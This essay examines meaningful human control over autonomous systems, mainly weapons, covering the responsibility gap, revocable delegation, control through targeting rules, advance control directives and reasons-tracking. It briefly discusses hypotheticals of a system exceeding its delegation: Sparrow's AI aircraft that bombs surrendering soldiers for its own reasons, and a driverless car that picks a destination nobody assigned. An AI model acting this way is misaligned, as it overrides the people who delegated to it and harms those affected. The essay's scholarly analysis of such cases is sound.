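# Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: Predictability, Transparency and Delegated Decisions

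## The demand for human control and the terms it uses

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep substantial control over, and with it responsibility for, systems that act without step-by-step human input. The idea developed in the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence generally. Most people in these debates accept that humans should control such systems, but they disagree about what counts as control once a person has handed a decision over.

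Some warships have a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to consider each one, so the crew switches the gun to automatic. Radar then detects approaching objects, a computer compares their speed and course with stored criteria, and the gun fires at whatever matches. No sailor chooses the individual target or the moment of firing, but someone decided whether, where and for how long the gun would run on automatic, and someone wrote the criteria. Whether the crew controls the shot depends on whether these earlier, more general decisions count as control.

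*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons cause, sets out the usual defence of sensor-triggered weapons. It is that the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where and for how long it runs, and that the two together make the use lawful. States seem to have found this good enough. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that Israel's Iron Dome and the Aegis naval system had been in service for some time with little objection to their autonomy. The institute thought this lack of concern worth studying. It would be useful to know why people seem to accept some machine-triggered force, and whether the same reasons apply to a weapon that roams, learns or works near civilians.

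### Autonomy, delegation and the loop

Delegation means handing a task or decision to a system within limits that a person sets. An autonomous system, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human input. Neither term implies much intelligence. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends the use of some fully autonomous weapons, gives the example of an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it runs the heating and cooling from then on. In one variant, he can change the setting only early in the morning and has no control over the device for the rest of the day.

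Governments have not agreed on what a weapon must be able to do to count as autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, compare two official definitions. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon can do that, so the debate is premature under this definition. The US Department of Defense required only that a weapon, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Iron Dome meets this definition, and a landmine arguably does too. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer the US definition as a starting point because it identifies the functions people worry about, though they add that it groups troubling weapons with ones nobody has challenged.

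A second set of terms describes the human's role. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, where the "loop" is the cycle from sensing to action. Later writers often say "off the loop" instead of "out of the loop".

| Position | What the person can do | Everyday example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve each action | A banking app that sends a payment only after the account holder confirms it | The Reaper drone, which releases a weapon only on its flight crew's command |
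| On the loop | Can watch and override | Cruise control, with the driver ready to brake | An anti-missile gun on automatic, with an operator who can stop it |
| Off the loop | Can do neither after activation | The thermostat that accepts new settings only in the morning | The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles for up to nine hours and attacks enemy radars with no operator approving the target |

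The boundaries between these categories are less sharp than they appear in the table. Human Rights Watch (2013) points out that the American category "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons with a human supervisor. It also applies its own label, "fully autonomous", to weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. An operator with half a second to press "stop", for example, is only nominally on the loop. More generally, the loop terms describe whether a person has a means of intervening, not whether she understands what she is approving or whether someone outside the loop had already made all the important decisions before activation.

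### Where the phrase came from

People had asked for "human control" of weapons before 2013. UNIDIR traces the words to a 2010 statement by experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and to a 2012 US directive. The organisation Article 36 added "meaningful" in April 2013, and Wood credits the addition to its member Richard Moyes. Diplomats then used the phrase regularly in talks on autonomous weapons, though they have since changed the wording.

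Moyes's organisation was responding to British policy statements that seemed to conflict. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, though, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on data from its own sensors. It considered this entirely legal, provided that the controlling system correctly applied international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

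The promise and the doctrine could coexist because nobody had defined human control. As Article 36 observed, no one envisages a weapon for which a human sets no parameters, so every weapon is already under human control in a minimal sense. The organisation therefore called for stricter requirements. The operator and those planning the attack must have adequate information about the target area, the reason a system has suggested a given object as a target, and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. These requirements must apply to each individual attack, which may include several target objects, rather than to a mission as a whole.

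Three years later, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the demand to two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Article 36 (2015) had already made the second point in a briefing on British policy.

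The first premise rules out very little, because somebody always sets some parameters. The second rules out more, including arrangements that appear to keep a human in the loop because a person approves every shot. Roff and Moyes readily concede that the two premises leave a great deal of room between them. They use "meaningful" mostly to signal that policymakers still have to define the control they want, and where policymakers draw the line will be a political choice. The paper lists conditions that tend to increase control: the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent; the user should have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; people should be able to act and intervene in time; and someone should be accountable.

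The first premise states what people find unacceptable but not why. One of the main reasons was already in the philosophical literature.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias (2004) introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap*, starting from the ordinary view that a person can justly be held responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had alternatives to choose from. This view works well enough for traditional machines. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and the operator, who can now foresee its behaviour, takes on responsibility by switching it on. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house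 with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

Machines that learn while in use upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the terrain it crosses, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the ground was to cross, and steers by comparing new views with old ones. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the fatal decision was based on data the vehicle gathered after landing. In a second case, a lift system in an office tower adapts to passenger flow and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had altered its own parameters since installation.

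The lift may be under excellent control by an engineer's standards, and its designers may even be able to prove that waiting times will converge on the best achievable average. But a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors on the way, and better programming cannot remove them all. Matthias does not accept a good average as an answer to who is responsible for a particular failure. Control became a moral question as well as an engineering one because a machine can perform as well as its designers hoped and still leave nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

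Matthias finds that the obvious remedy, having a human check each decision, would defeat the purpose of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, because the program is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist. His argument is weaker where he moves quickly from "could not predict this behaviour" to "cannot be responsible for it", since people do answer for risks they knowingly run. Roff, for instance, compares advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler cannot foresee everything the animal will do, but can still be guilty of failing to train or look after it.

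Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that the programmers should not stand trial if they warned the buyers of the system's limits, since autonomy means partly that the system makes choices they did not predict. Nor should the commanding officer, if the machine really chose its own target. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer in a way we would take seriously. Sparrow compares the case with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but too immature to answer for what they do. An army can decree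 that the officer will answer anyway, but it will then sometimes punish her for what she could not control.

Sparrow's argument depends on the words "really chose". He grants that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He also allows that if autonomy amounted only to some unpredictability, the officer might well answer for the result as she would for a stray artillery shell. He finds a responsibility gap only when the machine makes its own choices in some stronger sense, which he admits must remain "somewhat mysterious". His argument therefore does not apply to the ship's gun. Matthias requires only unpredictable learning, so he finds a gap even in the case of a lift. The two founding papers reach the same conclusion but differ on what breaks the link between person and outcome.

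Some philosophers think a volunteer could close the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since the officer has agreed to the terms. It is less clear that the officer would be to blame, rather than only formally responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and they expect that attributions without this basis would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. They instead require that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to someone who understands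 it.

Sparrow considered requiring a human to approve every shot. He thought this would avoid the problem only until the pace of combat and the ease of jamming communications pushed armies to drop the requirement. Even before then, a pilot may fire because software has marked an aircraft as hostile, and if the marking is wrong, it is doubtful how far the decision was hers. This point is close to Roff and Moyes's second premise, but it comes from an argument about responsibility.

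### Three purposes of control

People want human control to prevent harm and to respect the people whom a decision affects, as well as to keep someone responsible. These three purposes match the three main objections to autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find in the literature, and the three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini assign to the human. An arrangement for human control can serve one of these purposes and fail another.

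If the purpose of human control is to prevent harm, the human's job is to stop a faulty weapon before it hits civilians. Evidence could show that people do this badly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, suggested that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since fear and anger would not affect them, though he also warned of daunting technical problems. If machines did prove better, concern for harm would favour less human control of individual shots.

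Responsibility does not depend on outcomes in this way. If the scheme works at all, a blank-check officer gives victims someone to hold accountable but does not make any death less likely.

On the third view, a machine should not decide about a person's life, body or property, however accurate it becomes. The strength of this objection is that better technology cannot answer it, but that also means no trial or test could settle the matter. Writers differ on what respect demands. Sparrow holds that someone must at least accept responsibility for the decision to kill, since otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* requires more, namely that humans make such decisions themselves. An officer who sincerely accepts responsibility for a machine's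 choice of victim might meet Sparrow's standard but would fail this stricter one.

How much each purpose matters depends a good deal on the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about the Harpy because civilians may come into its path during nine hours of circling, and its sensors discriminate poorly. The ship's gun shoots at missiles, which have no dignity to offend, and the officer who switched it on can plausibly answer for it, so the remaining concern is mainly the risk of error. But the error to fear is mistaking an aircraft with people aboard for a missile, and then respect and responsibility matter as much as they do for any other weapon.

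## Must people control when and how every delegated action occurs?

Critics and defenders of weapons like the automatic anti-missile gun disagree about whether people have enough control if they decided to delegate the firing and set the criteria for it. The best-known statements of AI principles mention only the decision to delegate, but readers can easily take them to demand control over every action that follows.

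### What the statements of principle ask for

The fullest version comes from the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The statement's rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, one of the two philosophers who want a system's actions to respond to human reasons and to trace back to someone who understands the system. Under the heading of autonomy, the group holds that every autonomous technology must respect "the human ability to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions". It adds that this involves transparency and predictability, because without them users could not intervene in a system or shut it down when they thought it morally required.

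The Asilomar AI Principles contain a shorter version: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. Hundreds of people have signed the 23 principles, most of them scientists, AI researchers or people in industry. Ethicists have called the position that the two texts share "decide to delegate". On this view, people should always keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may give up a decision for a good enough reason, such as a machine doing the job better, and they should in principle be able to take it back, as a pilot does when she switches off the autopilot.

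In the European wording, "when" and "how" describe the act of delegating. A person chooses when to hand over a task and on what terms, but the wording does not require her to choose when or how the system then acts. Such a requirement would be a much stronger principle than the one the group stated.

Another worry is that the principle requires too little. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, put the Asilomar version to several researchers, and the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene replied that "it's not clear what it would mean to violate that rule". People make AI systems, so any decision a system makes is in some sense one that a human delegated to it. Greene adds that, whatever decisions machines make, "we want to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions". A system would then violate the rule by making a decision that nobody assigned to it. For example,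 a passenger may let a driverless car choose the route without asking it to choose the destination, and she could reasonably complain if it took her to a different restaurant because it had inferred that she was hungry.

The rule also has substance if one asks whose choice counts. The European statement mentions systems that classify people and impose fines. A public authority, not the motorist who is fined, chose to delegate the fining. The group argues for transparency and predictability because users need to be able to intervene, but the motorist is not a user in this sense. She would have to rely on other parts of the statement, such as its limits on classifying people without their knowledge.

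### The argument from revocation

The European group derives its demand for transparency and predictability in two sentences. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. People must choose what they delegate, and they must be able to revoke it.
2. Nobody can revoke what she can neither foresee nor observe.
3. So autonomous systems must be predictable and transparent.

The demand that delegation be revocable is too strong if it applies to single actions, because some actions, such as posting a letter or throwing a grenade, can't be undone. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid describes systems that would be dangerous to switch off. A driverless car on a busy road has to keep driving until it has pulled over, which might take a few tens of seconds. A self-steering ship may have to keep operating for several days until it reaches port,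 or else hold its position until a rescue crew arrives. McDermid calls the safe stopping point a "minimum risk state", and until the ship reaches it, the owner depends on the system she wants to stop.

The demand is more plausible if it applies to the arrangement as a whole. A person should be able to stop delegating further tasks, and to end a running task as soon as it is safe. This weaker version doesn't protect against a single irreversible action, where people would most want to intervene. McDermid answers that when nobody has the time, knowledge and skill to override a system, people exercise control by deciding whether to deploy it. They then need enough confidence beforehand that it will behave safely, ethically and legally. They need more evidence before the system starts if they will have less direct control while it runs.

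The second premise is false if taken literally. Anyone can unplug a machine without knowing what it was about to do. Computerised stock markets have an automatic version of this, which suspends trading in a share when its value leaves a defined range. Nobody has to foresee or watch the trades, though somebody had to work out in advance which values would indicate trouble.

But the European group wants a more demanding kind of revocation, in which users can step in when morality requires it. To have a reason to step in, a user needs information. University of York guidance adds that some of this information should come from outside the system. For example, a judge who receives a recommended sentence from a computer can compare it with the case law. Someone who knows only what the system tells her may end up clicking "OK" on whatever it proposes.

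The repaired premises support a weaker conclusion than the group's. A person needs enough information, early enough, to have a reason to stop the system or not to start it. She can sometimes get this by watching, and sometimes by knowing in advance what the system might do. A driver using cruise control does not have to predict each change of speed, because she can see the road and brake. The sailor cannot follow the gun's individual decisions, but he may know well enough what it will fire at. So the argument supports demanding more predictability where there is less transparency, and more transparency where there is less predictability, but it does not show that every system needs a high degree of both.

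The difference matters for the group's own position. The group describes some of the most powerful learning systems as opaque, with actions that are often "no longer intelligible" to humans. Few of these systems would be acceptable if every system had to be strictly predictable and transparent. Yet the group also expects AI to bring prosperity if people design and deploy it wisely.

### What a person might control

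A person who delegates could keep control over the decision to delegate, the rules the system follows, or each action. In Greene's example of a legged robot, the operator has decided that she is comfortable with the machine choosing where each foot lands, as long as this does not conflict with some higher-level command.

| What the person controls | The walking robot | The anti-missile gun | What she leaves to the machine |
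|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to delegate | She sends the robot out | An officer permits automatic fire | How to do the task |
| The rules | She also sets a destination and places to avoid | The crew also decide what speeds and courses count as a threat | How the rules apply to each step or object |
| Each action | She sets every angle of every joint | A sailor decides on every shot | Only carrying out the movement or shot |

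Control over the decision to delegate is necessary, but on its own it gives people little control over what the machine does. A general who told a machine only to win the war would still have made that decision. Greene raises the problem with an employee who is told to "go figure it out". The employer does not add that the employee must not murder anyone, break the law or spend all the company's money on one small problem, because she relies on assumptions they share. Greene asks how one can "delegate anything without delegating everything" to a machine that can act flexibly.

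If a person must decide when and how each action occurs, no action has been delegated, and the machine is simply a tool for carrying out her decisions. She can still delegate the work that leads up to an action. When software finds targets and an officer accepts or rejects them, the officer has delegated the search and the selection of options. But the officer has not delegated the shots, and a system that needs approval for each one is not autonomous with respect to firing. Requiring people to control every action of an autonomous system therefore amounts to prohibiting its use, so it cannot be a condition for using the system well.

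It is also unclear what counts as one action. The robot's walk across a room consists of steps, and each step consists of many small joint movements. A guided missile repeatedly corrects its course toward a target that a pilot chose, and nobody thinks the pilot should approve each correction. So anyone who demands control over each action has to say how large an action is. It is absurd to demand control over every small movement, but if a whole task counts as one action, a person can meet the demand by setting rules and pressing "start". Most of the serious disagreement is about cases in between.

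### Wood's case for controlling the rules

Wood defends control through rules and criticizes the demand for meaningful human control over "individual attacks", a phrase from Article 36. If the phrase means that a person must take part in each engagement, or at least oversee it, while it happens, then no off-the-loop weapon can satisfy the demand. Many people on both sides of the debate treat meaningful human control as a condition for permissible use, so this definition would be what Wood calls a "ban in disguise", ruling out every such weapon without anyone having to argue for a ban.

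Wood thinks the demand would also rule out things few people object to, such as anti-missile systems, active protection systems for vehicles, and cyber defences that must respond faster than a person could. It might even affect weapons with no autonomy, such as a munition that splits into several warheads with separate targets. If each warhead's strike is an individual attack, the person who fires the munition cannot foresee the conditions of each attack. Wood adds that the law of armed conflict uses "attack" more broadly, for concerted efforts that may include many strikes.

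The argument works against anyone who demands a human decision about each target at the moment of firing, but less clearly against the organisations Wood names. Article 36 allowed an individual attack to include several target objects, and it required a person with adequate information to take a positive action to start the attack. An officer who knows the area and launches an autonomous weapon against a group of tanks might well meet that standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini also distinguish Article 36's proposal for a legal requirement of control from calls for a pre-emptive ban. Human Rights Watch did want a ban, but it did not disguise this. In a passage that Wood quotes, it said that only a ban could guarantee control over individual attacks. Wood acknowledges that these groups have called for bans openly.

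Wood proposes that people should exercise control in what Sean Welsh called the "policy loop". In a 2016 article in The Conversation, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, Welsh distinguished the policy loop, where someone defines the rules a weapon follows, from the firing loop, where the weapon applies them. Programmers enter targeting rules into the Patriot air-defence system, which uses them to select targets, so Welsh counts setting the rules as an element of control. He contrasts Patriot with Skynet, the fictional system in the *Terminator* films, which has no human in either loop. For Welsh, a robot that follows rules people have written or approved is closer to meaningful human control than one that makes its own rules.

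According to Wood, deployers can shape the rules in several ways. The hardware already excludes some outcomes. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot hit a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Operational constraints exclude others, for example by limiting the area and time of day in which the weapon operates or by shutting it off automatically after an hour. Targeting parameters set which sensors the weapon uses, the confidence level required before it fires, and which markings rule out an attack. These limits do not put a person in or on the loop, but they narrow the set of things the weapon might do. Wood thinks a person who has narrowed it enough controls the weapon even when she can no longer reach it.

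### The tank and the bulldozer

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that combines radar with acoustic and seismic sensors. It can reliably distinguish tanks from cars, because tanks have a different shape and much more powerful engines, but it can't distinguish them from bulldozers or large farm vehicles. To make up for this weakness during the attack, a person would need to look at each vehicle before the weapon fired. Wood points out that she can make up for much of it beforehand by keeping the weapon away from construction sites and farmland, or by using it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks are still deployed.

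To take some invented numbers, suppose the weapon attacks nine out of ten heavy vehicles in its area, whatever kind they are. During the day there are ten tanks and ten tractors, so on average it attacks nine of each. At night the ten tanks are still there, but a single tractor is present on just one night in ten. The weapon still attacks nine tanks on average, but the expected number of tractors it attacks falls from 9 to 0.09. By choosing to launch at night, a person reduces the expected mistakes a hundredfold without improving the sensors.

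She could also change the targeting parameters, though each option has drawbacks. She could add a camera, which might recognise a bulldozer but is less useful in fog or smoke. She could require a match from every sensor before the weapon fires. This should reduce mistaken attacks, but a tank crossing soft ground may produce almost no seismic signal, in which case the weapon would not attack it. Wood suggests that she might reasonably switch off the seismic sensor in such terrain. Where she expects a greater variety of vehicles, she might require more sensors.

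This seems to be a real form of control. The deployer makes judgements that affect who lives and dies, she needs to understand the weapon to make them, and others can ask her afterwards to justify them. This also explains why the same weapon could be under adequate control in one place but not another. Near a working construction site, no combination of radar, sound and vibration would be good enough, and Wood agrees that using the weapon there would probably be unacceptable.

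But the example favours him in one respect, because the weapon has one known weakness, mistaking bulldozers for tanks, and the deployer knows roughly where bulldozers are. She would be much worse off if she did not know what her weapon tended to mistake for a tank.

### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood distinguishes two sorts of system to explain why this matters morally. A will-extending system carries out its user's decision. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and launches a weapon that can do so, each vehicle it hits is a result of his decision. A will-offloading system leads its user to give up making the decision.

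Wood holds that even if the weapon hits a bulldozer, it was still under meaningful human control, provided the soldier knew of the risk and accepted it. He compares the soldier with someone who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The thrower knows that civilians might be inside, and may have good enough reason to take the risk. If civilians die, that does not mean he had no control over the grenade. More generally, Wood argues that people control the processes they start but never fully control the outcomes. He makes a similar argument about weapons that scatter fragments.

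Wood's main example of will-offloading is decision-support software, which sifts intelligence and recommends targets. A person may approve every strike, which keeps a human in the loop, but Wood thinks the software can undermine human control more than an autonomous weapon does. The recommendation arrives before the person has formed a view, and it affects how she thinks about everything that follows. She may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If she comes to trust the software more than herself and defers to it, she has no control over the strike, even though she approves it.

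Wood considers the objection that a senior officer sets the parameters of decision-support software, just as a deployer sets the parameters of a weapon. He replies that the two cases differ in kind. The person deploying an autonomous weapon knows that it will soon be out of her hands, so she has to plan the whole engagement in advance, thinking through the targets, the bystanders, and the constraints that will keep the two apart. The person using decision-support software becomes involved only after it has made its recommendation.

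This reply is persuasive about how people should use the two kinds of system, but it does not show that they will. A busy commander could launch a weapon with the manufacturer's default settings and hardly think about the area. She would have offloaded her decision just as much as the analyst who approves every recommendation. Wood grants that good design and training can make decision support improve a person's judgement. So the distinction is between ways of using a system, which makes it more useful for judging a particular deployment than for deciding which weapons to permit.

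Wood's requirements for the user are also in some tension. He says that competence is key, and that a user must know a machine well enough to reasonably foresee its effects. But he also says that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful human control over the gun, and is exercising it negligently and criminally. These claims are consistent only if vaguely knowing that bullets come down somewhere counts as foresight. If the standard is that low, meaningful human control would give victims someone to blame but would do little to prevent harm. Wood accepts that control may be only a minimum condition, and that other legal and moral principles may still forbid a given use.

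### Advance control directives

To exercise control beforehand, people need a procedure for doing it carefully. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a document called an advance control directive, in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do during a period when nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, which dates from the 1970s. A patient states while she is still competent which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, she would refuse near the end of life, and others follow her wishes when she can no longer decide.

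Devitt is concerned with systems whose speed or numbers make them hard for people to monitor. A cyber defence acts too quickly for anyone to follow, an underwater vehicle on a long surveillance voyage acts so rarely that its supervisor stops paying attention, and a swarm has too many members to track. She suggests that commanders work through such operations in simulation first. Designers would slow the simulated cyber defence down so that a person could consider each decision, and speed the simulated voyage up so that its few important moments came close together. The commander would work through the simulation with legal advisers, technical experts and people with operational experience, then write and sign the directive.

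The document would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, and the missions it may carry out. It would record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, which functions the manufacturer and the commander each answer for, and what records the system must keep for later review. Devitt's less controversial examples are the rules for robots that search for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and autonomous cyber defence. She argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should set out why, but she does not argue that such weapons are justified.

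This improves on Wood's account by specifying what a competent deployer would have to do. Devitt also borrows a test of validity from medicine. A patient's consent may not count if her doctors gave her misleading or incomplete information. Similarly, a commander who has been told only part of the truth about a system has not freely authorised what it does. The careless commander with the default settings would also fail this test, since she would have had no real discussion with anyone about what might happen.

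But Devitt herself cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly, and patients and doctors find it very hard to discuss the possibilities in enough depth beforehand. She thinks people who want to deploy autonomous systems in war should take this seriously. She hopes that designers can limit a machine to functions for which planning does work, and that a machine, unlike a person, will not depart from what its commander authorised.

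That last feature is only partly an advantage. In the medical case, relatives and doctors interpret the directive, and they can notice when the patient's situation is one she didn't foresee. Nobody can do this for an autonomous system that is out of contact. At the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British, and Devitt herself concludes from this that commanders need to be able to depart from their plans.

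### What rules set in advance can miss

The most obvious objection to control through rules is that circumstances change after activation. The night-time launch depended on a forecast that farmers would be indoors. But during the harvest they may work through the night to get the crop in before it rains, which would make the forecast wrong even though the weapon and its rules hadn't changed. Wood concedes that circumstances can change, but says this is true of every weapon, since they can change even while a bullet is in flight.

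He is right that the difference is one of degree, but the degree matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a civilian vehicle enters the area in any given hour. Over nine hours, which is how long the Harpy can circle, the chance that this happens at some point is about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹). During a bullet's flight it is practically nil. The objection is therefore still a reason to limit duration strictly, and more strictly where people move around more. Wood can accept this, because he thinks that responsible use requires narrow limits of time and place, and that precautions must increase with the distance between release and impact. But such limits will not satisfy someone who wants a person to be able to stop the weapon. The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons seems to want both, since a summary from April 2026, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous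 Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), calls for timely deactivation as well as a defined perimeter and mission parameters that the system cannot significantly modify.

A related objection is that general rules miss particular cases even when nothing has changed. A rule to attack whatever matches the profile of a tank also covers a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it comes across a stranded boat full of civilians. Helping them might reveal its position, and a directive about surveillance may not mention rescue. Wood would reply that no law requires a weapon to detect such things, and that the deployer must keep it away from situations it cannot handle. This is a good reply when the deployer can list those situations and knows roughly where they occur, as with bulldozers, but it is weak when the exceptions are too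 varied to list.

The reply based on missed cases therefore still holds for open-ended tasks. An instruction to destroy armoured vehicles in one square tonight leaves comparatively little to settle later. Greene's "go figure it out" leaves nearly everything, and whoever gives a machine that instruction has little control over its rules because she has written very few of them. Wood largely avoids this problem because he excludes from his claim systems that keep learning in the field, and he thinks deployers should not leave a weapon's program open-ended. Deveraux (2026) likewise combines the human role in shaping mission parameters with certification and restrictions on use. Neither position supports treating the delegation of a broad goal as control.

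Another reason some people will reject rules is that a decision to kill someone ought to be a decision about that person. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies comes close to this view when it says that it is wrong to manage and decide about humans in the way we decide about objects or data. People who write a rule in advance cannot consider the individual who later matches it. Wood's reply that machines only execute processes and never decide anything does little to answer this objection, because the complaint is that no human considered the victim either. The objection stands if one accepts its premise about what people owe to those they kill. But the same premise would count against long-range artillery, whose crews seldom know whom they are firing at, and it gives no reason to demand control over each action when a machine is steering a ship or placing its feet.

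Wood assumes that those who develop and deploy autonomous systems act in good faith and at least try to follow the law. He argues that if we assume bad faith, no rules will matter and there is no point in discussing control. This is partly right, since requiring a soldier to approve each shot would not stop him from killing civilians if he wanted to. But most of the people whom rules have to restrain are neither malicious nor fully conscientious. They are in a hurry or under pressure to get results, and they may persuade themselves that the farmers are probably indoors.

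The assumption of competence is harder to grant. Someone who approves shots one at a time may hit the wrong vehicle once and notice before approving the next. But a mistake in the targeting parameters applies to every vehicle the weapon encounters, and to every copy of the weapon that uses the same settings, and the person who made it will probably find out only when the attack is over. Controlling the rules therefore requires more knowledge of the system, and more time to think, than approving a single shot, and Wood's argument holds only where deployers have both. It does not follow that people must control each action, since no one could do so at the speed of an anti-missile gun.

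## What makes control meaningful: responding to reasons and tracing responsibility

A person in the loop has little control if she approves a machine's every action without understanding it. The same is true of someone in the policy loop who writes the machine's rules without thinking about them. To explain what such people lack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the older debate on free will, in which philosophers ask when people control their own actions well enough to deserve praise or blame for them.

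In that debate, they start from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes like any other event. Some opponents think responsibility depends on a special human power to act free of such causes. If that were true, a decision passed to a machine, which has no such power, might no longer be anyone's responsibility. A compatibilist can instead ask what connection between person and machine would preserve responsibility.

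### Guidance control

In 1998 the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. She has guidance control when the mechanism leading to the action, usually her ordinary way of making decisions, responds to reasons and is her own.

A woman driving fast to get her father to hospital for his chest pains would still brake if a child stepped into the road, and she would slow down if the pain turned out to be indigestion. Her way of deciding therefore responds to reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides this capacity into receptivity, which is awareness of the reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see that she ought to go outside and help an injured stranger, yet be unable to leave the house.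 She is receptive but not reactive, and this excuses her for not helping.

The standard is moderate. It is enough that a person's way of deciding would respond to strong reasons in a fairly wide range of circumstances. If responsibility required her to respond to every good reason, hardly anyone who acted badly would be responsible for it, since acting badly usually means ignoring a good reason.

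The mechanism is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must believe, on suitable evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly blame or thank her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and can't blame the coin. But if a hypnotist had made her drive to the hospital, the decision would not be hers, however well she responded to children and traffic lights on the way.

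### From the driver to the car

Now suppose the woman's car drives itself. She tells it that her father may be having a heart attack and asks it to hurry. To apply guidance control to this case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on philosophers who argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain into the body and the tools people use. The "system" that has to respond to reasons therefore includes the car, the people who design, use and regulate it, and the roads it drives on.

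They explain what "responding" means using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone watching a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee. While he is away, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. He comes back, sees Federer win, and believes that Federer has won this year's final. Federer does go on to win it, so the viewer's belief is true, and he had good grounds for it. But he does not know it, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick held that a belief is knowledge only if it tracks the truth, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true.

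The car must track both the facts and people's reasons. Tracking the facts means that it would register a child on the crossing if there were one and would not if there weren't. Tracking people's reasons means that it would drive differently if they had relevantly different reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires that a system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".

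Requiring a system to respond to the relevant reasons is stricter than requiring it to get good results. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. The program had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

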